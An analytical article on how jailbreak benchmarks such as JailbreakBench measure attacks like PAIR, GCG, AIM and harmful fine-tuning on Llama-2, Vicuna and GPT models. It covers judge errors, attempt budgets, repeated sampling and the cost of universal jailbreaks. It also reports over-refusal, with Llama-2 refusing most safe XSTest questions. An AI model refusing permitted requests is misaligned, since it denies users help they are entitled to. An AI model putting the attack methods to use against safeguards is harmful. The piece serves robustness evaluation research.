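The best of the first three attacks succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama-2, and the fourth succeeded on 90% without any change to the model. Apart from errors by the judge, each rate is only a lower bound on the model's worst-case vulnerability. The true figure may be above 90%, since different attacks can succeed on different requests. The success rates of transfer attacks, such as GCG's 4% on GPT-4, are also only lower bounds, as Chao and colleagues point out.

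If we count only the most successful of the four attacks on each model, the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2 disappears, with both at a 90% attack success rate. GPT-4 looks the most resistant at 78%, but a better attack could change that.

The earlier gap was still real, because someone who copied AIM from a website would have got harmful answers from Vicuna and refusals from Llama-2. Most people who misuse a chatbot probably don't run research code, so a model that stops common attacks offers some protection against casual misuse. It offers much less against someone with time, skill and access to the weights.

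The system-message researchers also found 300 prompts that worked on the 7B Llama-2-Chat even with the long safety message in place. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B versions of Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna on just ten harmful examples, a method the benchmark's rules don't cover. The success rate on plain AdvBench requests then rose from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama-2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna, a difference of only four points despite Meta's months of safety training.

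Llama-2 still does well against fixed templates. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues combined six known jailbreak methods, including AIM, with every AdvBench request, for 3,120 attacked requests per model. Llama-2-7B-Chat responded safely to 86.5% of them, the highest rate of the eight models compared. Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B came next with 84.3%, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat was last with 21.7%. Llama-2 also had the highest rate on HarmBench's requests, at 89.7%. A short system prompt telling it to be a safe assistant raised its AdvBench rate to 95.5%.

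All eight were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and two were other models on the list with a reasoning mode switched on. Vicuna was not among them, so the results add no new evidence about the gap between it and Llama-2. Wang and colleagues didn't run PAIR, GCG or the fourth attack from JailbreakBench. A high safe rate against six fixed methods is no better guide to the worst case than a low ASR was in 2024.

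The false refusals were still there too. When Wang and colleagues applied the six methods to *XSTest*, Llama-2 refused 83.4% of all the requests. Even if it refused every one of the unsafe questions, it must also have refused at least 70% of the safe ones:

$$\frac{0.834 \times 450 - 200}{250} \approx 0.70$$

A safe question inside a jailbreak template looks suspicious, so these refusals are easier to excuse than a refusal to say where to buy a can of coke.

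## Can these success rates be used to compare models?

Chance can't explain the 69-point gap between Vicuna and Llama-2, but that doesn't show that the two rates measure the same thing. The position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Comparing three-year survival under an old medical treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail on coherence, however many patients the trial had.

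Chouldechova and colleagues take their worked examples from other studies. One is a 2023 test on Llama-2-13B-Chat in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method, Generation Exploitation, scored 89%. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and kept the best. They discuss JailbreakBench only in an appendix, crediting it with standardising more than earlier benchmarks and with discussing threat models. They argue that this is still not enough, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

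### How many chances did each attack get?

The success rate counts the requests on which an attack succeeded, regardless of how many attempts it made. For each request, PAIR could send the target model up to 90 prompts, while GCG and AIM each sent one.

If each try works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

At $p = 0.013$, a single try succeeds 1.3% of the time, and at least one of 90 independent tries succeeds 69% of the time, the same as PAIR's final score on Vicuna. PAIR's tries aren't independent, since it learns from each refusal, but the example shows why it makes little sense to compare PAIR's 69% with AIM's 90%.

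Comparing models under the same attack is easier to defend, because the attack gets the same number of chances against each model. The exception is GCG on the GPT models, which were attacked with strings made for Vicuna.

### What the judge's errors imply

Llama Guard's validation figures couldn't have produced the March scores on Vicuna, which were all above 53%. The same check works for any judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. With one answer per request, the expected score is

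$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

This is a weighted average, so it must lie between FPR and TPR. The three March scores on Llama-2 also don't fit, since they are all below Llama Guard's minimum of 7%.

AIM's 79% success rate on Vicuna is the best test of the formula because it comes from one answer per request, with no search. If Llama Guard wrongly counted 7% of failures as successes, it must have detected at least 79% of the real successes, compared with 53% in the validation set.

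For Llama-3-70B, the final judge, the range runs from 11.6% to 94.5%. An expected score of 0% on Llama-2 is therefore impossible if the validation figures apply. Even if AIM failed on all 100 requests, the chance that the judge would wrongly count none of them is

$$(1-0.116)^{100} \approx 0.000004$$

or about one in 226,000. The judge's error rates must have differed between models, attacks or both.

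Such differences can create a gap between the measured rates of two equally safe models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mistakes on the second model are mostly false positives. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a jailbreak but rarely made that mistake on other models.

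Comparing the models fairly requires checking the judge separately on each model's answers, but Chao and colleagues published one set of error rates for all four. Of the 200 attack prompts in their final validation set, 160 were made on Vicuna, 20 on Llama-2, the other 20 on Mistral and Llama-3, and none on the GPT models.

False positives are much less of a concern for Llama-2's near-zero scores than the 11.6% rate in validation suggests. The validation set included helpful answers to harmless questions, which are much easier to mistake for jailbreaks than plain refusals are. PAIR's March run also suggests that false positives on Llama-2 were rare. In the March paper's example settings, PAIR uses the benchmark's own judge, Llama Guard, during its search. If the actual run did the same, Llama Guard classified about 8,800 replies from Llama-2 and labeled roughly four as jailbreaks.

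Judge errors could inflate Vicuna's scores more, because it refused less often. But the judge would have to err very often to close the gap. For Vicuna's true success rate under PAIR to be only 10%, the judge would have had to count about two-thirds of the failed attempts as successes.

### Which answers mislead judges?

In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the kinds of failed answers that judges mistake for successes. Their scoring system gives the judge a checklist for each question, with an average of 4.3 things that a useful harmful answer would contain. The score is the share of those items in the answer, so an answer can earn partial credit.

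They used a language model to identify five kinds of failed answers, then measured how often each judging system counted them as successes. HarmBench's judge wrongly passed 64% of answers that merely rephrased the request and 36% of garbled ones. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, wrongly passed 39% of answers that misunderstood the question. The checklist system's error rates ranged from 4% to 9%. JailbreakBench's Llama-3 judge was not in the comparison, so these figures can't be used to correct its leaderboard. But the differences between kinds of failure make it plausible that a judge's accuracy would vary by attack, since GCG's strings may produce more garbled answers than PAIR's readable prompts.

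Judges can also miss harmful answers. Huang and colleagues found that answers to PAIR often carried safety disclaimers or an educational framing, which led earlier judges to overlook harmful content. They report a similar problem with GCG. This matters for Llama-2 because the point about plain refusals doesn't cover harmful answers that a judge missed.

Huang and colleagues' results for PAIR differ greatly from JailbreakBench's. In their test, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 13.9%, GPT-3.5 scored 11.4% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 14.7%, whereas JailbreakBench's final rates were 0%, 71% and 34%. They didn't test Vicuna. The questions, scoring and GPT releases all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change comes from the judge. Still, Llama-2 resisted PAIR much better than the GPT models did in JailbreakBench, but not in Huang and colleagues' test.

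### The same attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested both of the open model families in JailbreakBench's first results. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier assigns each answer a risk score. Qwen3-30B judges each answer by StrongREJECT's written criteria.

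| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Keywords | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| PAIR | Classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-30B | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| GCG | Keywords | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| GCG | Classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| GCG | Qwen3-30B | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| Average of all eight | Keywords | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| Average of all eight | Classifier | 15% | 28% | 18% |
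| Average of all eight | Qwen3-30B | 10% | 47% | 23% |

Vicuna has the highest average success rate under all three judges, which supports the direction of JailbreakBench's result, but the size of its lead varies widely between judges. It leads Llama 2 by 42 points under the keyword judge, 37 under Qwen3-30B and 13 under the classifier. For PAIR alone, the classifier gives Llama 2 a higher rate than Vicuna, 60% compared with 44%.

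The classifier's results are weak evidence for that reversal. It appears to be the one Chao and colleagues tested for the March version, where it missed 74% of the jailbreaks in their labelled examples. It also scored one of the eight attacks at 0% on all three models, while Qwen3-30B scored it at 37%.

Keyword matching can overstate how often attacks succeed. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a 96% success rate when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to these attacks, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

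PAIR and GCG also had smaller budgets than in JailbreakBench, with at most nine tries instead of 90 for PAIR and 250 steps instead of 500 for GCG. Budget differences like these can determine which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found one attack 32 points ahead of another, then 50 points behind after they changed how many tries each attack got and how its search was arranged.

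### What one answer per prompt hides

Greedy decoding can hide rare failures. If a prompt draws a harmful answer from Llama-2 once in every hundred tries under random sampling, the leaderboard would most likely record a refusal. But someone who sent the prompt 100 times would get at least one harmful answer with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with no attack and no change of wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. In an informal manual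 review, the share was about 42%.

Part of the rise comes from the judges' false positives, which accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers has a 39% chance of accepting at least one of 50. Some of the accepted answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. But the manual figure is well above zero, so repetition probably produced some harmful answers that a single try missed.

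The study is limited to three small models and 50 requests, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once and claimed no statistical significance. They didn't validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, and they also used it to guide PAIR's search. The 42% figure rests on subjective judgment. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes reveal harmful behaviour that training had only made rare, or come partly from sampling so many answers.

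Chouldechova and colleagues had found a similar effect on Llama-2-13B-Chat. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 answers per request, it climbed as the temperature rose. A 20% success rate with one answer could mean that one request in five always works and the rest never do, in which case 49 tries still give 20%, or that every request works one time in five, in which case at least one of 49 tries succeeds for nearly all of them. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second case, which can't be distinguished from the first with only one answer per request.

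Repeated sampling would affect all four models, and Vicuna might still be easier to jailbreak than Llama-2. But Vicuna's attack success rate, already 90%, can rise by at most 10 points, while Llama-2's could rise a long way from zero. Greedy decoding may therefore overstate the gap that a persistent user would find.

### The requests and the length of the answers

Some of JailbreakBench's requests may not be harmful, such as the ten for tailored legal, economic or medical advice, which many people would consider ordinary. Huang and colleagues found that the Llama models they tested refused requests for both legal and financial advice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only the legal ones, and the GPT models didn't reliably refuse either. A model that answers a tax question is not necessarily less safe than one that refuses.

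The final judge reduces this problem because its instructions require harmful, unethical or illegal content before it counts a response as a jailbreak. But sound legal advice may never meet that standard, in which case an attack would fail on the request whatever the model did. Still, the whole category can change a score by at most ten percentage points.

Huang and colleagues also reviewed six request sets, including JailbreakBench's. They found questions that models don't refuse even without an attack, questions with artificial backstories, questions whose answers would be equally useful for harmless purposes, and questions too vague to score. They started with 1,823 questions and ended with 200, most rewritten.

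The mix of requests can change which of two close models has the higher success rate. On the 27 requests from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge, PAIR scored 81% on Vicuna and 70% on GPT-3.5. On the 55 that Chao and colleagues wrote themselves, it scored 58% on Vicuna and 65% on GPT-3.5. It scored 0% on Llama-2 in every group of requests.

The 150-token limit applied to all four models but may have affected them differently. A model that starts with a long disclaimer could reach the limit before it gets to anything harmful. Huang and colleagues kept the first 512 tokens, following *HarmBench*, which had found that measured success rates fall as answers get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges make different mistakes on long answers, because adding text to a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless. A longer limit might therefore have raised or lowered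 JailbreakBench's scores, and nobody has rerun the original leaderboard to find out.

### Measuring robustness in 2026

Some newer tests also measure the attacker's effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak for each of four leading models, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber or biological weapons.

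The cost estimates differed by more than a factor of a hundred. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked across every domain cost $58, and finding one for its weakest domain cost $24. FAR.AI also jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

Comparing models by the price of breaking them avoids the problem of comparing one try with 90, because more tries cost more money. But the price still depends on which attacks were tested. Grok 4.5 can be broken for $58 or less, while a different kind of attack might break the two stronger models for less than $14,000. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

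Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra.
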